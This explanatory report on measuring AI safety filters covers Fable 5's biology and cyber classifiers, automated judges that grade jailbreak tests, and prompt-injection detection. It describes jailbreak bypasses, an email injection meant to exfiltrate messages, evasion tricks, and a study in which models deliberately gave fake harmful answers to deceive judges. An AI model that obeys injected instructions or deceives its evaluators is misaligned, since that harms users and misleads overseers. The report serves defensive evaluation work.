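Another result in the launch announcement has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that an outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and that the model had complied with none of them. This is good evidence about attackers who copy known techniques in a single message, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how often a newly invented technique would succeed. Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a report in which Amazon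 researchers described a way around the safeguards.

### Fable 5's safety margin

For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough for Fable 5, which could help with real laboratory work and might attract well-funded attackers. These attackers can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Much legitimate research also looks dangerous, since vaccine developers, for instance, may have to grow the pathogen their vaccine targets.

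Anthropic therefore launched the model on June 9, 2026, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic later explained that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier, which would have delayed access for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company calls this extra coverage a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin on the cybersecurity classifier as much larger than in any earlier launch. A margin also limits the damage from a weak attack, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary will reach only harmless requests and needs a better attack to reach the dangerous ones.

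The fallback to Opus 4.8 also made each false alarm less harmful, because the user got a notice and a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. By the break-even rule above, less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold. Just under 5% of sessions triggered the fallback. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges in the example, since a session can contain many exchanges, but it suggests that the classifiers flagged a much larger share of exchanges.

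### What users ran into

The average also hid differences between users, since a geneticist might trigger the classifier in every session and a novelist might never trigger it. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a launch-day request to rewrite salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA data, in another programming language. Fable 5 flagged the request at once and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Earlier Claude models had helped Patro with several similar conversions. The task was software engineering, and it probably looked like biology only because of the program's subject.

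More complaints followed when Fable 5 returned on July 1 after the government lifted its export controls. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected screenshots that users had posted on X. The flagged questions included ones about caterpillar metamorphosis, mitochondria and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. One screenshot showed a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". The screenshots show that the classifier was flagging school biology far removed from anything a weapons programme would need, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because people post the refusals that surprise them.

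Whether these were false positives depends on the reference labels. Flagging a question about caterpillars was a mistake if the labels are based on harm, but correct if they are based on what Anthropic meant to block, which was almost all biology. Anthropic has used both definitions. In August it wrote that blocking legitimate biology users had produced a high number of false positives. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under this second definition, a company could lower its false positive rate by deciding to block more.

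The fallback also caused trouble for outside testers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the coding tool Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Anyone using that tool to measure Fable 5's abilities had to search the logs to find out which model had produced the answer.

### What the redeployment changed

The July complaints were mostly about biology, but the classifier Anthropic had just changed was for cybersecurity. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work within the classifier's safety margin.

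Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though the company gave no figure for them. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

The 99% figure is the closest thing to a published miss rate in the Fable 5 case. It covers one known technique that the developers had trained the classifier to stop, so they should have expected a high score. It is weak evidence about techniques the developers haven't seen, and no evidence about biology.

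### The August rewrite

On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one retrained on a rewritten constitution. The new rules describe harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could ask about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

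A company can reduce fallbacks in several ways. If it only raises the threshold, it gets fewer false alarms but more misses. If the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, false alarms can fall with no increase in misses. The company can also change its rules to allow requests it used to block. Anthropic describes the August update as a better classifier with a boundary closer to the dangerous requests, which combines at least two of these methods. Readers can't tell from the 85% figure how much each contributed.

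An 85% cut in flags also doesn't show whether misses rose. In the worked example, it would reduce 5,095 flags a day to 764. Those 764 could consist of all 95 harmful exchanges that the old classifier caught and 669 false alarms. But they could also consist of 48 harmful exchanges and 716 false alarms, in which case the new classifier would miss about half of all harmful exchanges instead of 5%.

On misses, Anthropic reported only that it had verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%, and for a harm as severe as a biological weapon, that difference matters far more than the reduction in fallbacks.

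The expert feedback counts in the update's favour. Biologists are qualified to say that a question about blood tests poses no danger, and a classifier trained on broad rules could not have established that by itself. The experts commented on the rules, but Anthropic did not say that they also checked the finished classifier's decisions.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 was released in September with the August biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeats the 85% figure, but as a reduction in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas in August it was a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. The two measures would normally differ, because research questions still triggered the classifier and would count only in the August measure. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions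 on medical or biology questions, which is broader than Anthropic's September wording.

The main change in Fable 5.1 was to the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users, and elsewhere in the same announcement called this 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop came from a new rule that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. The classifier was therefore supposed to pass some requests in September that it had been right to flag in August. The new rule may well be a better policy, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities, but the drop it caused isn't evidence that the classifier became more accurate. The new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

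The change also had a commercial motive. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Annoyed customers give a company a steady reason to reduce false alarms, but a person who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report the miss.

Fable 5.2 was released on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the August and November reductions in biology were measured the same way, about 9% of the launch level would remain (0.15 × 0.60). They probably weren't, so the 9% figure is only a rough guide.

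Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Life scientists and security teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Vetting can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an impostor who writes the same request, which adjusting a classifier's threshold cannot do.

The table sets out what Anthropic reported about each kind of error.

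| Change in 2026 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| June: launch of Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of the bug bounty |
| June 30: new cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure given | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked |
| August: new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | "Would still generally trigger" |
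| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code | No critical-severity jailbreak found |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks | As robust as Fable 5.1, no figure given |

Anthropic published figures for nearly every reduction in false alarms, but it did not publish, for any of these changes, the share of harmful biology requests that got through. The failed searches for jailbreaks, especially those by outside testers, are some evidence that the filter can withstand skilled attackers, but they do not measure how often it misses undisguised harmful requests.

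Anthropic could make the missing comparison fairly easily. It could run the June and August classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, all kept out of training, and publish the share that each one missed, as it has already done for its research probes. A breakdown by topic might show attackers where the classifiers are weakest, but a single overall miss rate for each would help them very little.

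## Automated judges as graders of safety tests

When researchers test a system with harmful requests, the attack success rate they publish is usually the share of attacks that an automated judge counts as successful. People seldom check more than a few hundred of the answers, so the published figure depends on the judge as well as the system.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge's verdict from what testers want to know, which is whether an expert applying the policy would call the answer a violation. They treat the published rate as an estimate of how often an expert would do so. If the judge is poor, the estimate will be poor no matter how many answers the judge has marked.

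### How a judge's errors enter the figure

A reported attack success rate includes both correct and false flags, just as a filter's flag rate does. The same formula applies, with the true success rate in place of prevalence. False flags distort the results of the safest systems most. For example, a judge might catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. If a system gives harmful answers to 60% of attacks, the reported rate is 58%. If it gives them to 2%, the reported rate is 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate.

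A judge can also rank two models in the wrong order if it misses more harmful answers from one than from the other. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 20% of attacks and model B to 30%, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers from each. The judge catches 95% of A's harmful answers but only 60% of B's, because B surrounds them with warnings. The reported rates are then 23% for A and 21.5% for B, so B looks slightly safer even though it is more dangerous.

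The rule for counting successful attacks also affects the results. Many testers call an attack successful if the judge flags any one of several attempts. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred harmless answers. Chouldechova and colleagues liken using mismatched measures of success to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

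### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

Developers usually validate a judge by showing that it agrees with people on a fixed test set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that this agreement largely disappears on answers to jailbreak attacks.

The researchers tested four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B) on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. They used five attack methods: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, screened the answers, and people labelled only the ones it flagged, scoring each from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. When they rechecked 90 of the hired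 labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful (22%), so nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT flags they checked were wrong. The paper obscures this by swapping the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, printing 78% as the harmful share. It also reports that the number of answers falls as the harm score rises, which fits 22%. In one place it gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. Neither error affects the paper's main result.

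The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the labelled answers, balanced so that half were harmful for every pairing of model and attack. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy depended on which model had written the answer. On direct prompting, for example, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama's answers to 58% for the larger Gemma's.

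A different threshold would not have helped much. Random guessing would score a harmful answer above a harmless one half the time. On Llama's answers, JailJudge did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Adding more judges did not help much either. A majority vote can cancel out independent mistakes, but these judges were making the same ones. On several requests they were almost unanimous and still mostly disagreed with the human labels. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that the other three all got wrong.

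### Correcting a success rate by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

Correcting for the judge's precision can change which attack looks strongest. An attack with a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 20% has a corrected rate of 18%, while one with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60% has a corrected rate of 30%. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N went from the highest reported rate to the lowest corrected one. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it has many chances to produce a harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

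The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, one flagged answer gives a 22% chance of a real success, and ten give about a 92% chance of at least one. Judges repeat their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

The correction deals only with false alarms. A complete version also counts the harmful answers that the judge passed:

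true rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of passed answers that are harmful

The study gives no value for the last term because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed. The study's corrected rates are too low if the judge missed much harm. As with a filter, precision measured on a balanced sample also doesn't apply to a test in which harm is rare.

### A sample that is hard by construction

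The "coin flip" in the title refers to the judges' accuracy on answers that another judge had already flagged. The researchers chose this sample because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. But sampling this way lowers measured accuracy even if the judges are good.

Suppose two judges each mark 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. Each catches 90 harmful answers and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones, so each is right 90% of the time. People then label only the 180 answers that the first judge flagged. If the second judge makes many of the same mistakes, it might flag 84 of the 90 harmful answers in this group and 54 of the 90 harmless ones. The same judge would then be right on only 120 of the 180 answers, or 67%.

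So the near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to a whole test. It still casts doubt on published success rates, because those rates count flagged answers, and the judges did very badly on flagged answers. Errors in the human labels can't explain the low accuracy, since a perfect judge would still score about 95% if one label in twenty were wrong.

### Where judges and people agreed

Other studies report much better results. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels on 93% of 200 answers, half of which it had flagged. Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, matched them on only 82%, so a more capable model is not automatically a better judge.

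Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were misses. It was right about 99 of the 100 answers it flagged, but 13 of the 100 it passed were harmful. These two figures fill in the complete correction. For a reported success rate of 10%:

true rate = 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 21.6%

Multiplying by precision alone would have given 9.9%. Kumar and colleagues call their rates "mild under-estimates", which is fair for a high rate (a reported 60% becomes about 65%) but possibly not for a low one. The 13% is probably too high for a model that refuses nearly everything, because it comes from a pool that includes models with no safety training.

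*Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), which tests models that read images, compared its automated judge with people on 50 answers and found 94% agreement. The attack success rate was 72% by the judge's labels and 78% by the people's. Those figures imply that all three disagreements were harmful answers that the judge missed.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three commercial models in English and Hausa. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with two human experts on 234 of 270 answers. It passed 26 harmful answers as safe and flagged 10 harmless ones as harmful. Said and Sani report a false positive rate of 3.7% and conclude that the judge is rarely too strict, but they divided the 10 false positives by all 270 answers. The rate is normally calculated over harmless answers only, and there were about 75 of those, which makes it about 13%. The false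 negative rate, reported as 9.6%, is also about 13% when calculated over harmful answers only. The judge made more false negatives than false positives mainly because most of the answers were harmful.

Said and Sani also suspect that the judge favours models from its own family. In a separate check of 150 answers, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. If the three models had equal shares of the sample, the gap is about four answers, so the evidence for favouritism is weak.

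### When harmful answers are rare

Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested automated judges on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. They put benign requests on sensitive topics to 20 models and had people label 1,435 answers. The human labelers found 45 harmful answers (3.1%), while a majority vote of the automated judges flagged 352 (24.5%). Their reported error rates imply that about 26 of the 352 flags were correct, a precision of about 7%, and that the judges missed about 19 harmful answers.

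Most of that low precision comes from how few of the answers to benign prompts were harmful. With the same error rates on a sample that was half harmful, about 71% of flags would have been right. But the judges also made more errors on these answers, wrongly flagging 23% of harmless ones and missing 42% of harmful ones, compared with 10% and 18% on answers to harmful prompts. Tan and colleagues found that judges reacted to sensitive vocabulary in harmless answers and missed harm written in an informational tone. The sample included only ten benign prompts, so the exact rates could easily change with different ones.

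The studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because each drew a different sample.

| Study | Answers that people labelled | Share harmful | Result for the judge or judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged by another judge, then balanced | 50% | 53–57% accuracy |
| Kumar and colleagues | Half flagged, half passed | 56% | 93% accuracy, mostly misses |
| *Scenes as an Attack Surface* | Random sample of 50 | 78% | 94% accuracy, only misses |
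| Said and Sani | Stratified random sample | About 72% | 87% accuracy, more misses than false alarms |
| Tan and colleagues, benign prompts | Answers to ten prompts | 3% | About 76% accuracy, mostly false alarms |

A judge's errors are mostly misses when most answers are harmful, because it has few chances to raise a false alarm, and mostly false alarms when few answers are harmful. Few answers in the last row were harmful, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 97%.

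About half the answers in each of the first two rows were harmful, so prevalence can't explain the gap between them. Selection explains part of it, because Kumar and colleagues' sample included answers that the judge had passed, many of them presumably simple refusals. Distribution shift may explain the rest. Their check used three sets of harmful requests but none of the five jailbreak attacks whose success rates were later measured with the same judge. The 93% agreement on requests without jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge grades answers to attacks.

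A judge's agreement with people can also change with the model whose answers it grades. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, compared two judges' verdicts with people's on answers from five models. A GPT judge raised few false alarms, but its agreement with people was especially low for DeepSeek and Qwen3. Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. A judge validated on one model's answers therefore needs to be checked again before testers use it on another's.

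### An apology at the start of the answer

An automated judge can match human labels by relying on a superficial feature of the answers. If most of the safe answers in a validation set begin with an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will do well on it.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether an added apology changes the verdicts of 11 automated judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 models. Each judge compared two copies of the same answer, one with an added opening line that apologised and declined to respond. The rest was identical, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy as safer almost every time. Command R tended to prefer the copy without the apology, and Command R Plus nearly always gave a tie.

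The effect was much smaller when the two answers came from different models, as they would in a real comparison. Adding the apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Changing the order in which the judge saw the two answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Panels of judges reduced these effects but did not remove them.

The judges are now old, and they compared pairs of answers instead of marking each one as harmful or harmless, so the figures can't be converted into an error in a success rate. But the weakness matters for safety tests, because Said and Sani found that models often refused at first and then provided the harmful help anyway. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening would mark such an answer as harmless.

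### Judges that enforce different policies

Some disagreement between judges is about policy, as with the self-harm reply that Llama Guard's guidelines forbid and AILuminate's standard allows. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on harmful questions, with and without documents to draw on. Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard judged the same answers. The kappa for each pair was between 0.47 and 0.66. The judges' flag rates were fairly close overall but differed more for particular harms.

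| Share of answers flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but has no separate policy on fraud. A developer who used it alone could report that a model almost never helps with scams, even if this were false. Readers couldn't detect the error from the overall rate.

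Judges are also less accurate on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges and recommends reporting results under several judges. This lets readers see how much a result depends on the choice of judge, though it won't reveal errors that all the judges share.

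### Judges on Chinese answers

The largest comparison of judges in Chinese is C-SafeQA, a benchmark that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Judges the Judges?* Four models answered 538 plain questions and 8,877 disguised versions of them, and seven judges marked the answers. About 20% of the answers to disguised questions were harmful according to the reference labels. The last column below shows the success rate that a tester relying on each judge would have reported, calculated from that share and the judge's error rates.

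| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Precision | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 65% | About 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 57% | About 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 56% | About 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 14% | About 64% |

The reported rate of harmful answers would range from 7% to 64% for the same set of answers, depending on the judge. YuFeng-XGuard comes closest to the correct rate of 20%, but partly by luck, because it missed over a third of the harmful answers and raised enough false alarms to offset them. A judge can therefore report the correct rate without flagging the right answers. Accuracy is even less informative here. Six of the seven judges scored between 80% and 84%, and a judge that never flagged anything would have scored about 80%.

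One disguise scattered a harmful phrase through otherwise ordinary text. The judges caught between 1% and 14% of the resulting harmful answers, so a majority vote would have missed nearly all of them.

Three language models assigned a reference label to every answer, and a fourth reviewed the cases on which they disagreed. Three human experts checked a sample of 20% of the unanimous cases and 40% to 80% of the others. Many of the judges' apparent errors are therefore disagreements with other language models. Some also depend on an unusual policy, under which a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking counts as unsafe.

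Chinese alone is probably not the main difficulty. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human annotator on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and found a kappa of 0.86. Sonnet also received the original harmful request, which may have made disguised answers easier to recognise. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o flagged 24 of about 315 Chinese answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 31. The totals are close, but the two judges may have flagged different answers.

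### Answers that sound harmful but don't work

Most of these studies measure whether a model complied with a request, not whether its answer would help anyone do harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* were told to ignore technical accuracy, so they could count an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. If only workable instructions counted as harmful, the judges' precision would be lower still.

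A model can also give a useless answer on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it, and pretending to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. Many chose to pretend, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. In one example, QwQ-32B explained how to make two poisons that don't exist.

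The researchers then told the models to produce such fakes and tested them on eight judges. The fakes fooled all eight to some degree, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. StrongREJECT failed even with GPT-5-mini as the grader, although its designers meant it to distinguish useful answers from mere compliance. The original Llama Guard did best, but probably only because it flags so little overall.

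The models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that they can deceive judges but doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary tests. If the behaviour is common, published success rates overstate the danger. A developer might also train a model to stop giving harmless fakes and count the change as a safety improvement.

Panfilov and colleagues could detect the deception with linear probes on the models' activations. They first checked the probes on mathematics problems with known answers, where the probes separated deliberate errors from correct solutions. An outside tester who sees only a model's text can't use this method.

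Judges also make the opposite error. Indira Saravanan and Fraser scored accuracy separately from harm and found that the judges had passed some answers that were correct and probably harmful. Many of these concerned nonviolent crimes or historical events, and in others the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only. The judges' ratings depended on an answer's tone, but the answer would help a criminal only if its facts were right.

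Panfilov and colleagues note that people without expertise can't verify a chemical recipe from a leading model either. Hiring more ordinary labellers wouldn't solve the problem, so high agreement between them and a judge may only mean that both accept the same fakes. A chemist could see that a poison doesn't exist. To estimate how much dangerous chemistry a model gave away, testers need chemists to read a sample of the passed answers as well as the flagged ones. They can then use the chemists' findings to correct the judge's total.

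## Screening for security and privacy risks

Many security and privacy risks can't be judged from the text alone, whereas a chemist can recognise a fake poison by reading the answer. An instruction in an email is dangerous if the AI agent reading it can send money, but harmless if the agent can only write summaries. Sharing a patient's diagnosis with a pharmacist is routine, but putting it in a letter to an employer is a privacy breach. Classifiers that screen for these risks mostly receive the text with little or no information about what the agent is allowed to do or who is entitled to know.

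### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent uses tools to open web pages, read files and run code. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in content the agent may read, hoping the agent will obey it as if the user had written it. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to send recent internal messages to an outsider. One public page containing an injection can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target.

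An injection detector is a classifier that reads this material and estimates the probability that it contains an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares several kinds. The simplest weighs how often each word appears, and others are small language models trained on labelled examples. For the detectors they trained themselves, the researchers picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on validation data:

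F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall (the detection rate). Precision depends on how common attacks are, so the threshold with the best F1 does too. A threshold tuned on data full of attacks will usually produce too many false alarms on ordinary web pages, where attacks are rare.

An agent may read a page as text or look at a screenshot of it, and a detector that reads only text will miss an instruction in an image. Even a detector with access to the whole page often lacks the information it needs. For example, software documentation contains many legitimate instructions to run commands, and whether a coding agent should follow one depends on what its user asked for.

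The damage that hidden instructions can do depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read one folder can't delete files or send email, whatever hidden text it obeys. Some defences therefore check the agent's actions against fixed rules instead of looking for malicious text. A rule might stop the agent from sending files to any address the user hasn't approved, even if a detector missed the attack.

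*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this approach. An automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds revising its attempts to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary application code that checked each answer before delivery, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That task was fairly narrow, though, because a developer knows in advance which secrets to protect but cannot list every harmful action.

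### Detecting cyber misuse

The user may be the attacker in cyber misuse, whereas the user is the victim of a prompt injection. Fable 5's cyber filter has the same two stages as Anthropic's weapons filter, a probe followed by a larger classifier. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful exchanges altered to resemble likely jailbreaks, then added attacks from automated red teamers. The company gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

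The filter is good at recognising undisguised attacks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. The detection rate doesn't show how much useful progress the model had made by then.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a filter that also works in stages, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The first stage only checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry. A second model classifies the type of threat, if any, that an answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, a classifier on Astra's activations can also pause an answer while another check runs.

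A request's topic is much easier to recognise than the user's intent, since defenders and criminals may send the same request. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit. It completed 92% of the same tasks through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, so the difference came from what OpenAI knew about the user.

A detector can also miss work spread over several conversations. OpenAI gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Coverage can also depend on the interface. OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, but doesn't run it on Astra in one of its programming interfaces. For some requests on another interface, the monitor can't connect successive steps or pause the work.

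### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test consists of attacks written before testing begins. It can show that known attacks still fail after an update, but a real attacker will read the failed attempt and try something else.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes a test that imitates this process. The testers first define what counts as a successful attack, then run the agent in a sealed environment with realistic pages, tools and invented private data. If the first injection fails, one model reviews what the agent did and explains why the injection failed, and another uses the explanation to rewrite it. The testers reset the environment before every attempt.

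Defences often do much worse in tests with adaptive attacks than in tests with fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against fixed attacks on a small open model let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) found smaller but consistent increases in the attack success rate against a defence called DRIFT. The rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini, from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

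On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. A useless defence would therefore have scored 99.7%. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless testers also report the rate without it.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, with both kinds of attack.

| Test of Mythos 5 | Attempts per scenario | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success |
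|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, fixed attacks | 100 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker, safeguards on | 200 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Computer use, adaptive attacker, safeguards on | 200 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Web browsing, professional red teamers, safeguards then in use | 10 | 6.5% | 25 of 129 (19%) |
| Web browsing, updated safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The last column matters more when an attacker can keep trying, since one success may be enough. In the coding test, more than 99.5% of attempts failed, but the attacker succeeded at least once in over a quarter of the scenarios. Models with the same single-attempt rate can also differ after repeated attempts. Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 all had a single-attempt rate of 0.1% on the fixed attacks, but after 100 attempts their rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%.

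The browsing test shows that a safeguard can work well on one model and much less well on another. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8. Equivalent safeguards reduced the count to 5 for Opus 4.8, but only to 25 for Mythos 5. Anthropic then updated the safeguards, after which attackers succeeded in no scenarios against Mythos 5 and one against Opus 4.8. But these were the attacks that had prompted the update, so the results don't show how well the new safeguards would work against red teamers who had studied them.

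These figures could be too high or too low. Anthropic points out that its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk being detected with each attempt. But the coding attacker had learned its methods on earlier models, so an attacker trained directly on Mythos 5 might have done better.

OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much depends on the choice of measure. In its internal tests, Astra resisted hidden instructions in 99.79% of queries. In tests by Gray Swan, a security company, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts don't explain the gap. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time:

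1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.031

Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder for Astra than OpenAI's internal tests, because OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red in those tests. Even the 8.5% result didn't come from attacks adapted to Astra, because Gray Swan had collected its 1,810 attacks in competitions months before the model's release.

The same problem affects tests of cyber misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then attacked the model and its filters together. Previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. But automated searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, which tests limited to the old jailbreaks and their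 variations would have missed. OpenAI then added countermeasures.

An adaptive test is informative only if its attacker is capable. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an attack program that learns from its successes, but the program never succeeded against most configurations, so the paper does not count this result as evidence that the defence works. Anthropic's internal test of Fable 5 is more convincing because its automated attacker did well against other models. The attacker completed 73% of a set of cyber tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5.

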